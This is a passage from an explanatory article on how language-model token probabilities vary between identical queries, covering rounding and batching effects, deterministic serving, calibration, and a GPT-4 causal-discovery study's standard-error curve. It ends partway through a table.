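# Random variation in language-model token probabilities and the confidence judgments built on them

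## What a token probability is and why it can change between identical queries

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far, and the software then picks one. Many people read that probability as the model's confidence. For example, a program can accept a "yes" that has a probability of 0.97 but pass the question to a person if the probability is 0.60. Researchers have also used GPT-4's probability of "yes" to decide which causal links a statistical search may draw between variables.

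A model that returns 0.97 for a question may return 0.96 or 0.94 when it is sent exactly the same question again. If the cut-off is 0.95, a drop to 0.94 changes the decision. How much this matters depends on how far the number moves and how close it is to the cut-off.

### From logits to probabilities

The last stage of the model's computation gives each token a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For token i with logit zᵢ:

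pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that the name "temperature" comes from a formal analogy with statistical mechanics.

Suppose the vocabulary held only "yes", with logit 2, and "no", with logit 0. At T = 1 the two exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so "yes" has probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and "no" has 0.12. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the logits and raises the probability of "yes" to 0.98. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the original logits and lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.73. Temperature changes the gap between the probabilities but not the order of the tokens.

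Services that expose these numbers usually return the log probability, or logprob, which is the natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and lower probabilities have negative logprobs. Here the logprobs are −0.127 for "yes" and −2.127 for "no". They differ by 2, the same as the gap between the logits. For a yes/no choice, this gap is also the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of "yes". Statisticians also call the log-odds the "logit".

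A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the others always get some of the probability. Adding a third token, "probably", with logit 0 lowers "yes" to 0.79 and gives "no" and "probably" 0.11 each. One common correction is to divide the probability of "yes" by the sum for "yes" and "no", which gives 0.88 again. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compute a model's confidence in its own answer this way. *System1-Arena* (2026), which reads label probabilities from open models, also adds in the capitalised forms "Yes" and "No". The corrected figure does not show how much probability went to neither answer.

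### Token probabilities read as confidence

The appeal is mostly practical. One query returns a graded number where the text alone gives a bare verdict. The obvious alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence in words, and the older evidence counted against that: Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recounts findings that stated scores were overconfident and bunched on a few round numbers. (On post-2025 commercial models Hsiao finds that a carefully worded request for stated confidence now does better.)

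OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, gives an example of a judgment built on token probabilities. A model sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it gives "Art" 97.23 per cent and "Sports" 1.39 per cent. The guide suggests filing a headline automatically if the top category's probability is above some threshold and sending the rest to a person. Google's counterpart, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), uses 90 per cent as an example threshold and adds a second rule, which is to flag the case if the log probabilities of the top two candidates are too close.

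A rule like this can look sensible and still do little work. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested one on 495 claims that people had already checked against source documents. A cheap model kept the claims on which its probability was high and passed the others to GPT-6 Astra, an expensive one. The combination matched the expensive model's accuracy at about a third of the cost. But passing on the same share of claims at random did just as well, so the confidence figure had earned nothing measurable. (The cheap model's probability came from a built-in list of verdicts instead of from text tokens, though the rule has the same shape.)

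Fewer services now return token probabilities. Hsiao reports that Claude has never returned them, that Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onward, and that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, for at most five candidate tokens, compared with twenty for GPT-4o. Do Rosario and Atef found that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok silently ignored such requests when tested in July 2026. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can still read all the probabilities.

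### Three kinds of randomness

A user who sends the same question twice and gets different results may be seeing any of three things, which people often confuse.

The most familiar source of variation in the output is the random draw of each token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.88 and "no" has 0.12, software that picks tokens at random in those proportions will write "yes" about 88 times in 100. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random choice controlled by the temperature; at temperature zero the software should, in theory, always take the most likely token. The draw alone doesn't change a token's logprob, because logprobs describe the distribution the software draws from.

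The probability distribution itself can change when an identical query is run again. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 a prompt made of the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025. The logprob of a given first token varied around an average. This variation comes largely from rounding. Computers round as they add long lists of numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which can depend on which other requests share the processor. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the most probable token, but the probabilities still vary. If "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change which one is more probable.

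The remaining source of variation is the text the model has already written. Each token's probability depends on the text before it, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the current British head of state. A model that has written "the current year is 2021" goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, while one that has written 2024 names King Charles. In both cases, the name has a probability close to 1 by the time the model reaches it.

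To find such turning points, Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an answer, then replaced each token in turn with likely alternatives and had the model finish the text many times from each one. In one quiz question, continuations from the early tokens led most often to the correct actress, Robin Tunney, but at the 34th token the outcomes shifted abruptly to the wrong actress, Mia Sara. The method needs many samples. *Forking Fast* (2026) cuts the number about fourfold by pooling information shared by neighbouring positions, and it locates the turning points with no loss of accuracy.

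A little algebra shows what goes missing when someone reads only the last token. Write r for the reasoning text. The overall probability of "yes" is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

p(yes | question) = Σᵣ p(r | question) × p(yes | question, r)

A single query returns only the last factor, the probability of the answer given one particular reasoning text r. Suppose half of all reasoning texts end with "yes" at 0.99 and the other half with "yes" at 0.03. The average is 0.51, but each query looks confident. Welch and colleagues found a related effect in models that answer questions about images. In one of their examples, the correct length was 2 inches, and the model answered 3 both with and without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the probability of 3 rose as the text approached that answer and ended higher than it was without reasoning,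 by which point it measured agreement with the model's own text.

It can be impossible to tell from outside whether an answer changed because of the random draw of tokens, run-to-run variation in the token probabilities, or different reasoning before the answer. Ozelim and Zenil sent Claude Fable 5 byte-identical prompts a second time and got the same answer in 86 per cent of cases. The service returns no logprobs and rejects any temperature setting, and the model may do some reasoning before it answers, so the changes in the other 14 per cent could come from any or all of these causes.

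### From a moving number to a decision

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single measurement from the average. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) run the same input many times and compute the standard deviation of each token's probability across the runs. It would be zero if the system were perfectly repeatable.

The standard error is the typical error of an average. For M independent measurements, it equals their standard deviation divided by √M, so quadrupling the number of queries halves it. Four queries that hit the same server in the same second may share the same disturbance, in which case averaging them reduces the error less than averaging four independent queries would.

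A rule might accept an answer only if the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold of 0.95. If four identical queries return 0.94, 0.96, 0.955 and 0.965, someone who sent only the first would reject the answer, though any of the other three would have led them to accept it. The average is 0.955. The standard deviation is about 0.011 (dividing the summed squared deviations by three, one less than the number of measurements, as is usual for small samples), and the standard error is half that, about 0.005.

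Propagation means working out how uncertainty in a measured number becomes uncertainty in anything computed or decided from it. In the example, the average is 0.005 above the threshold, or about one standard error, so the long-run average could easily be below it. The result of a single new query is even less certain. If the values follow a bell curve, it would fall below 0.95 about one time in three. If the threshold were 0.90, the decision based on the same four numbers would not be in doubt.

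How large a variation looks also depends partly on whether it is reported as a change in probability or in log-odds. At temperature 1, a small change d in the log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1−p) × d. Raising the log-odds from 2 to 2.2 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.90, while raising them from 6 to 6.2 raises it only from 0.9975 to 0.9980.

A sensitivity analysis is broader because it tests how much a conclusion changes when its inputs or assumptions vary, including the measured probability, the threshold, the wording of the question and the temperature. Sending the same query a thousand times would shrink the standard error to almost nothing, but it would not show whether a slightly different wording gives 0.80.

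### A stable probability can still be wrong

Repeating a query also cannot show whether the model's confidence is justified. That depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 0.9 confidence, about nine in ten are correct. In an OpenAI example, GPT-4o was asked whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace held enough information to say which concepts she built with Charles Babbage. It answered "True" at 99.59 per cent, though the article covered the matter only in part.

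Games of chance allow a cleaner comparison, because there the odds are known. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, a workshop paper from November 2025, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten tasks such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a card. Each task came in a plain version and in one that asked for a "fair" or random choice. The prompts told the model to reply with the result only, which keeps written reasoning from steering the answer. The authors took five samples per version and averaged the probability of the reply. These are some of the averages for the version that asked for fairness or randomness:

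| Task | True odds of any one outcome | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Roulette wheel | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Month and day | 0.0027 | 0.028 | 0.6 |

Every reply was a valid outcome, but none of the probabilities matched the true odds. On two of the prompts, both models gave the same answer in all ten of their samples, "heads" on one and "4" on the other. Asking for fairness cut GPT-4.1's probability for a playing card from 0.4 to 0.13 but raised DeepSeek-Chat's from 0.6 to 0.994, and DeepSeek-Chat nearly always picked the seven of hearts. Toney-Wails and Wails call GPT-4.1's result for month and day near-perfect because it is off by only about 0.02, but that makes the probability ten times too high.

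Five samples per version is few, and one DeepSeek figure is hard to reconcile with the rest. In the plain die task, the average probability of its reply was 0.3, yet it answered "4" all five times. Independent draws at that probability would produce this in about one of every 400 sets of five. The coin result does not depend on these details. GPT-4.1's probability of 0.999 for "heads" is very stable, and it measures how likely the model is to write "heads" rather than how likely a coin is to land heads. In follow-up chats, both models stated the correct odds in words.

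Ozelim and Zenil found a similar split on a larger scale, using puzzles for which they could compute an exact reference distribution. Some models answered up to 92 per cent of the puzzles correctly. But of the 46 models whose probabilities they could read, 45 gave probabilities farther from the reference than a predictor that treats every possible next symbol as equally likely. The models were not given the assumptions behind the reference, so part of the distance may come from different starting assumptions rather than bad inference.

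## Repeated runs on the same hardware: how far a token probability moves

Fu and colleagues ran open models on processors they controlled, which makes it much easier to trace run-to-run variation to the computation itself than it would be with a commercial service.

### Fifty runs of the same question

The experiment used four models of similar size: Google's Gemma3-12B, Meta's Llama3.2-11B, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B. (The number before the "B" is the model's parameter count in billions.) Each model ran on four types of processor: NVIDIA's A100, RTX A6000 and H200, and Huawei's Ascend 910. Every run used a single processor.

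Graphics processors (GPUs) usually handle several requests together as a batch, because that keeps more of the hardware busy. Fu and colleagues picked ten test questions at random from MMLU, a collection of more than 15,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. They tested each question in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16, where the other questions also came from MMLU, and ran each configuration 50 times.

Because a token's probability depends on the text before it, the comparison stops at the first token where any of the 50 runs departs from the rest. Before that point, every token j in the vocabulary has a probability pᵢⱼ in each run i, and Fu and colleagues compute two measures of how much it moves over N runs:

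σⱼ = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ⱼ)² ]

Rⱼ = maxᵢ pᵢⱼ − minᵢ pᵢⱼ

Here p̄ⱼ is the average over the runs. The first measure is the standard deviation, with N rather than N − 1 in the denominator, which makes a difference of about 1 per cent when N is 50. The second is the range, the gap between the highest and lowest values, which tends to grow with the number of runs. The estimated standard deviation has an error of roughly σ/√(2(N−1)), or about 10 per cent of the standard deviation for 50 runs and 35 per cent for five.

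Fu and colleagues looked at the ten most probable tokens at each position. For about 90 per cent of these tokens, the probability had a range below 0.01 per cent over the 50 runs. Only about 1 per cent reached a range of 5 per cent, for example from 0.475 to 0.525.

The 90 per cent figure offers limited reassurance because at most positions one token holds nearly all the probability, so the other nine on the list are close to zero and have little room to move. Roughly 90 per cent of the listed tokens had an average probability under 0.1. The 1 per cent figure is more useful. A hundred positions contain a thousand listed tokens, and 1 per cent of those is ten. If they come in pairs, with one token gaining what another loses, about five positions in every hundred have a probability that swings by 5 percentage points. An explanation a few hundred tokens long would contain several such positions.

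Token probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely moved between runs, and those in between moved the most. The paper's abstract gives the sensitive range as 0.1 to 0.9, but its results section gives it as 0.2 to 0.8. Movement increased with batch size for every model and processor. The choice of processor or model made almost no difference, though Llama3.2's probabilities moved slightly less than the others. Fu and colleagues also found similar movement across four versions of Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. The smallest sometimes wrote nonsense, which added noise to its results.

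They conclude that one run may be enough to estimate how much random variation could affect an answer, because the token probabilities from that run show which tokens were close in probability. For a yes/no classifier, this means an answer at 0.99 will hardly move between runs, while one at 0.6 could move by several percentage points.

### How other people's requests change a sum

The variation begins with rounding. Suppose a computer could keep only three significant digits and had to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He gives eight numbers whose true total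 is zero. Adding them in different orders produces 102 different results.

A language model's logits come out of a very large number of such sums. The harder question is why the order of addition should differ between two identical requests. A common explanation is that a GPU works on thousands of things in parallel, and the pieces finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order to this kind of thread scheduling. (The NeurIPS conference lists the paper under a new title, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.)

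Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. In modern software, the order in which parallel parts of the computation finish normally doesn't affect the logits computed from a text. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same numbers.

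The batch of requests processed together differs between runs. The software divides the work according to how much there is. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums from start to finish. When the batch is small, that would leave cores idle, so the software may split each long sum across several cores and combine the partial totals. Both methods are mathematically correct, but they round at different points. A user's request is batched with whatever else has arrived at that moment, so the rounding depends on traffic the user cannot see. The same thing happens on other kinds of processor.

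Fu and colleagues kept the number of questions in the batch fixed for each set of runs, so the differences presumably came from the lengths of the other questions in the batch, which change how much text the processor handles at once.

A server can also change the order by reading a long prompt in several chunks, or by reusing stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested this with the model Llama3.1-8B on vLLM, a widely used open program for running language models. Under standard settings, the complete set of logits matched exactly in 177 of 296 comparisons between different batches, but in only 3 of 14 comparisons between a fresh prompt and one that reused stored results. Measuring variation by repeating a prompt can mix these two conditions, because the server may compute the first query afresh and reuse stored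 results for later ones.

### Why middling probabilities move most

The p(1−p) rule for small changes in the log-odds comes straight from softmax. With two tokens whose logits differ by z, the probability of the first at temperature 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and its rate of change is

dp/dz = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = p(1−p)

If z varies from run to run with a small standard deviation s, the standard deviation of p is about p(1−p) × s. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues give the same explanation, and they checked the logits directly. On the A100, the logits varied by about the same amount whatever the token's probability, so softmax causes the smaller variation in p near 0 and 1.

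The table shows how a standard deviation of 0.1 in the logit difference affects four probabilities. The last column gives the exact result of moving z down or up by 0.1.

| p | p(1−p) | Standard deviation of p | As a share of p | p after a shift of −0.1 or +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 9.9% | 0.0091 or 0.0110 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0048 | 9.5% | 0.0455 or 0.0550 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 5% | 0.475 or 0.525 |
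| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0048 | 0.5% | 0.945 or 0.955 |

The same disturbance moves a probability of 0.5 about five times as far as one of 0.95. Probabilities near a threshold of 0.95 therefore move fairly little, though an answer at 0.955 is still only about one standard deviation above the threshold. The fourth column is for readers who work with log probabilities, which follow a different pattern. A small change in z changes ln p by (1 − p) times as much, so log probabilities move most for the least probable tokens.

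The rule can be checked against a case published by Yuan and colleagues, in which two runs of a model on the same question produced identical text up to a certain word. For the next word, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91. The second run gave "have" 46.65 and "know" 46.64, so it continued with "have". The gap between the two words' logits, calculated from the logarithms of these probabilities, shrank from 0.125 in the first run to almost zero in the second. The gaps between "have" and the three other tokens they list stayed the same, which means that only the logit for "know" had dropped, by 0.125. By the rule, this should lower the probability of "know" by 0.4975 × 0.5025 × 0.125, or 3.12 percentage points, and it actually fell by 3.11.

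The figure of 0.125 probably comes from rounding. The model ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step moved the probability by three percentage points and changed the word.

The rule fits the measured curve less well. Fu and colleagues describe the movement as similar for all probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, but if the noise in the logits is constant, the standard deviation at 0.5 should be 2.8 times that at 0.1 and 1.6 times that at 0.2. Extra candidate tokens can't explain the discrepancy, because they change the result by a factor of at most 1.4 if each logit varies independently by the same amount. "Similar" is roughly right from 0.2 to 0.8, but given their finding about the logits, the curve should fall well before it reaches 0.1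 or 0.9.

The noise level of 0.1 in the table is about twice what would put a token among the 1 per cent that moved most in these experiments. Fifty draws from a bell curve typically span about 4.5 standard deviations, so a range of 5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. At p = 0.5, that requires noise of about 0.044 in the logit difference. This comparison need not hold for other systems, and the GPT-4 study in the next section fits its own error curve.

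### Other number formats and several processors

Fu and colleagues list eight limits to their study. They tested only four models of similar size and one family of models of different sizes. Each run used a single processor from one of two manufacturers, with the BF16 number format and a temperature of 1. All the prompts were MMLU questions in English. More than 50 runs might have widened the ranges.

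Running the model on a single processor is probably the most important of these for users of large commercial models. Fu and colleagues treat it as the best case, since splitting a model across several processors adds sums whose order can change. Temperature also matters, because halving it doubles the noise in the logits but also pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 1, where noise has less effect.

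Yuan and colleagues had already run four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They used twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. At each position up to the first difference in the text, they measured the standard deviation of the top token's probability across configurations, then averaged over all these positions. In BF16 the averages were between about 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. In FP16, another 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits and so has steps eight times finer, they were between 0.03 and 0.09 points. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, the variation almost vanished. All these averages understate the variation for a contested token, because they include the many positions where the top token's probability is near 1 and hardly moves.

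Yuan and colleagues found slightly less variation with larger batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found more. The two studies measured different sources of variation. Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers and types of GPUs at each batch size, while Fu and colleagues repeated runs on the same hardware. The result from Fu and colleagues is therefore the relevant one for someone who repeats a query on one machine. The decrease that Yuan and colleagues found is also small. For one model on one set of problems, the average variation fell from 0.376 points at a batch size of 8 to 0.344 at 32, and some of their other comparisons go the opposite way.

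### When the answer itself changes

At temperature zero, a small shift in token probabilities changes the text only where the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, but one such change can alter everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". At 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

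Two runs can word a response differently and still reach the same final answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the final answer changed when only the load varied on a server running SGLang, another open program for serving models. The answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems (2.5 per cent) in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

Models that reason at length before answering have more opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek reasoning model the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across their twelve configurations was 9 percentage points in BF16, or nearly three problems, and zero in FP32. A similar-sized model that doesn't reason at length had a standard deviation under 2 points in BF16.

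The largest effects come from hosted models. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) sent multiple-choice questions from eight tasks to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed and ran each model on each task ten times. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

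They also counted the questions on which all ten runs gave exactly the same wording, and those on which all ten chose the same option. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6 per cent of the questions about following directions, though the wording was identical on only 46 per cent. On college mathematics, it chose the same option in all ten runs on half of the questions, and its wording was never identical across all ten. Agreement was lower for longer outputs.

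The study also reports a 70-point gap between best and worst possible performance, which is larger than the difference between any two of its actual runs. The gap compares an imaginary run that gets a question right whenever any of the ten runs did with one that gets it wrong whenever any of them did.

Atil and colleagues saw only the text and not the probabilities, so they could not trace the differences to rounding. They suspect that the differences arise because hosts mix different customers' requests, and the title of the version published in December 2025, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, emphasises the hosting. Their one good piece of evidence is that the smaller Llama 3 model was deterministic when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, whereas the hosted copy chose the same option in all ten runs on only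 22 per cent of the college mathematics questions. The local test can't rule out the possibility that a host also changed its hardware or software between runs.

A query that asks for a single "yes" or "no" keeps small differences from growing from token to token, because no earlier generated text can diverge. The verdict can still flip if its probability is close to 0.5 or to a threshold.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

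One remedy is to compute with more digits. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who relies on a single run at temperature zero, but FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each piece to 32 bits just before use. It needs 34 per cent less memory than FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4 per cent of responses diverged. More digits make the rounding errors smaller but don't fix the order of the sums, so results still differ occasionally.

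The alternative is to fix the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, so that the order stays the same whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

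The open serving programs vLLM and SGLang now both offer this as an option. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the feature is in beta and users must switch it on. It works on recent NVIDIA processors and some from AMD and Intel. The page of the same name for vLLM's Huawei edition covers two product lines so far. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, also off by default.

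The slowdown from deterministic inference depends heavily on the set-up. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* put it at 34 per cent, against 61.5 per cent for the Thinking Machines version. On larger models spread over four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes of the two programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing determinism slows down every other request in its batch, in one test by 56 per cent, and suggests this may be why deterministic serving was still largely confined to debugging and verification at the start of 2026.

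Newer designs add less time. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the values that determine which one the software uses, so each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant shape, because most fast kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape.

A deterministic mode doesn't guarantee identical numbers for every model. Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's mode passed all their comparisons with Llama3.1-8B. With Gemma3-4B, the logits matched in only 193 or 242 of 296 comparisons between batches, depending on the attention kernels, compared with 70 under the standard settings. vLLM's list of validated models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. Qin and colleagues also wrote their own serving program, with a formal proof that the logits do not depend on the batch. It passed all 5,488 comparisons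 on seven models but runs more slowly than the standard programs.

Customers of a hosted model can't change its kernels or its number format. OpenAI offers a seed setting, but the developer zansara points out that the company promises only its best effort to make outputs repeatable and warns that changes to its systems can still alter them. With a model such as GPT-4, the practical option is to repeat the query and measure how much the results vary.

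## Estimating a standard error from five GPT-4 queries: the causal-link study

In *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery*, Takayama, Okuda and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 yes/no questions about cause and effect. They asked each question five times, averaged the probability of "yes" and estimated a standard error for the average. They first posted the paper in February 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in May 2025.

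The main experiments used GPT-4-1106-preview, a model from late 2023, so the numbers are weak evidence about current models. The method still applies to any model that returns log probabilities, which was one of Takayama and colleagues' criteria for choosing GPT-4.

### A causal search in four steps

Causal discovery is the task of working out from data which variables affect which. A program takes a table of measurements and returns a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that A affects B. When the data are few or biased, some arrows can point the wrong way. In one of the study's examples, a search through 1,000 workers' health-screening records produced an arrow from HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months) to age, which blood sugar cannot change. An expert could rule out such arrows in advance, but gathering expert judgments systematically is hard, so the study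 used GPT-4 as the expert.

The procedure starts with a statistical search that uses no outside knowledge. Takayama and colleagues used three standard algorithms: PC, Exact Search and DirectLiNGAM. They also repeated each search on 1,000 random resamples of the data and recorded how often each arrow appeared.

In the second step, GPT-4 explains whether the first variable in each ordered pair affects the second. Most versions of the prompt include results from the statistical search, such as the list of arrows, how often each one appeared in the resamples, or its estimated strength. One version leaves these results out and relies only on GPT-4's training.

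The third step converts the explanation into a probability. A new prompt presents the earlier question and GPT-4's answer as an exchange with an expert. It then asks whether changing the first variable would have a direct or indirect impact on the second, and allows only "yes" or "no". The program runs this query five times with the same explanation and reads the probability of "yes" each time.

The last step is a second search, constrained by the answers. An average below 0.05 forbids the link, and an average of 0.95 or more forces it if the algorithm allows forced links. For averages in between, the search determines whether the link is included.

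In the health example, GPT-4's average probability for every arrow into age rounded to 0.000. Under two versions of the prompt, the second search no longer drew any arrow into age, and it found the arrow from age to HbA1c that the first search had missed. GPT-4's averages for that arrow were 0.723 and 0.176, too low to force the search to include it. Ruling out the reverse direction was apparently enough for the algorithm to find the arrow in the data.

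The constraints usually helped on public datasets too. On German weather data, the DirectLiNGAM graph at first needed 10 arrows added, removed or reversed to match the reference graph. With GPT-4's constraints, and no statistical results in the prompt, it needed 4. A survey, *Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024), groups the study with methods that give a language model's knowledge to a standard algorithm before the analysis, rather than use the model to correct the result afterwards. The newer *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* also gets constraints from a language model, which it treats as an imperfect expert.

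### Averaging the five probabilities

Write Lₘ for the log probability of "yes" in query m. The average is

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ exp(Lₘ), with M = 5

The exponential turns each log probability back into a probability before the averaging, and this order affects the result. If two queries return probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, their average is 0.055. Averaging the log probabilities and then taking the exponential gives 0.032. With a cut-off of 0.05, the link would be forbidden under the second method but not the first.

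Takayama and colleagues average over the five queries because GPT-4's log probabilities show what they call "a slight fluctuation". They interpret the mean, p̄, as GPT-4's confidence that the causal effect exists, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it is simply the likelihood of the model choosing that token.

### One curve through 1,650 averages

Appendix D of the paper pools results from four datasets to assess how reliable p̄ is. They cover cars (5 variables), German weather stations (6), proteins in immune cells (11) and the health records (7). A dataset with n variables has n(n−1) ordered pairs, so the four contain 20, 30, 110 and 42 possible links. The study used nine combinations of algorithm and prompt on the first three datasets, which have 160 possible links in total, and five on the health records. This gives 9 × 160 + 5 × 42 = 1,650 averages, each based on five queries.

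The study also averaged the probability of "no", written r̄. If GPT-4 gives no probability to any other token, r̄ should equal 1 − p̄, a condition the paper calls faithfulness. A straight line fitted to the 1,650 points came close to this:

r̄ = −1.002 p̄ + 0.990

On this line the two averages add up to about 0.99, although the sum is much lower for some links. A second line, SE(r̄) = 0.933 SE(p̄) + 0.0015, relates the two standard errors. Under perfect faithfulness the slope would be 1, because any rise in the probability of "yes" would come with an equal fall in the probability of "no".

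The central result is a curve for the standard error of p̄:

SE(p̄) = 0.0694 − 0.2783 (p̄ − 0.5)²

Takayama and colleagues chose this formula because it fits the shape of the data, not because they derived it from how the model works. The estimated standard error is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to about 0.013 at the two cut-offs, 0.05 and 0.95. Fitting the same formula to "no" gave almost identical coefficients, 0.0692 and 0.2780, but this adds little support because the probability of "no" is nearly one minus the probability of "yes" in every query.

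The curve's coefficients give a maximum of 0.069 at p̄ = 0.5, whereas the paper's text gives the maximum as 0.062. This discrepancy does not affect the estimate of 0.013 at the cut-offs. The curve also turns slightly negative when p̄ is below about 0.0006 or above 0.9994, which is impossible for a standard error. The error is at most 0.0002, but it affects many links. For the prompt without statistical results, the paper prints averages for 92 links in three of the datasets, and 52 of them round to 0.000.

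### Reading the curve as noise in the logits

A simpler formula avoids the negative values. Since p(1−p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², multiplying by 0.2783 gives

0.2783 p(1−p) = 0.0696 − 0.2783 (p − 0.5)²

This formula differs from the published curve only in the constant, which is 0.0696 instead of 0.0694. The paper gives its constant an uncertainty of 0.0007, so the two formulas agree within the error of the fit. Softmax produces a standard error proportional to p(1−p) when the noise in the logits is the same at every probability.

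The size of that noise depends on what the study means by "standard error", for which the paper gives no formula. The usual definition is the standard deviation of the five values divided by √5. In that case, the standard deviation of a single query is √5 × 0.278 p(1−p), or about 0.62 p(1−p), and the standard deviation of its log-odds is about 0.62. If the study plotted the standard deviation itself, the log-odds standard deviation would be about 0.28. The usual definition is more likely, since the appendix later uses the standard error as the uncertainty of the five-query average.

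The table shows what noise of 0.62 would mean in practice. The values for probabilities above 0.5 mirror those below it.

| p | Published curve | 0.278 p(1−p) | Standard deviation of one query | One query with log-odds 0.62 lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 or 0.0019 |
| 0.05 | 0.0130 | 0.0132 | 0.030 | 0.028 or 0.089 |
| 0.2 | 0.0444 | 0.0445 | 0.100 | 0.119 or 0.317 |
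| 0.5 | 0.0694 | 0.0695 | 0.156 | 0.350 or 0.650 |

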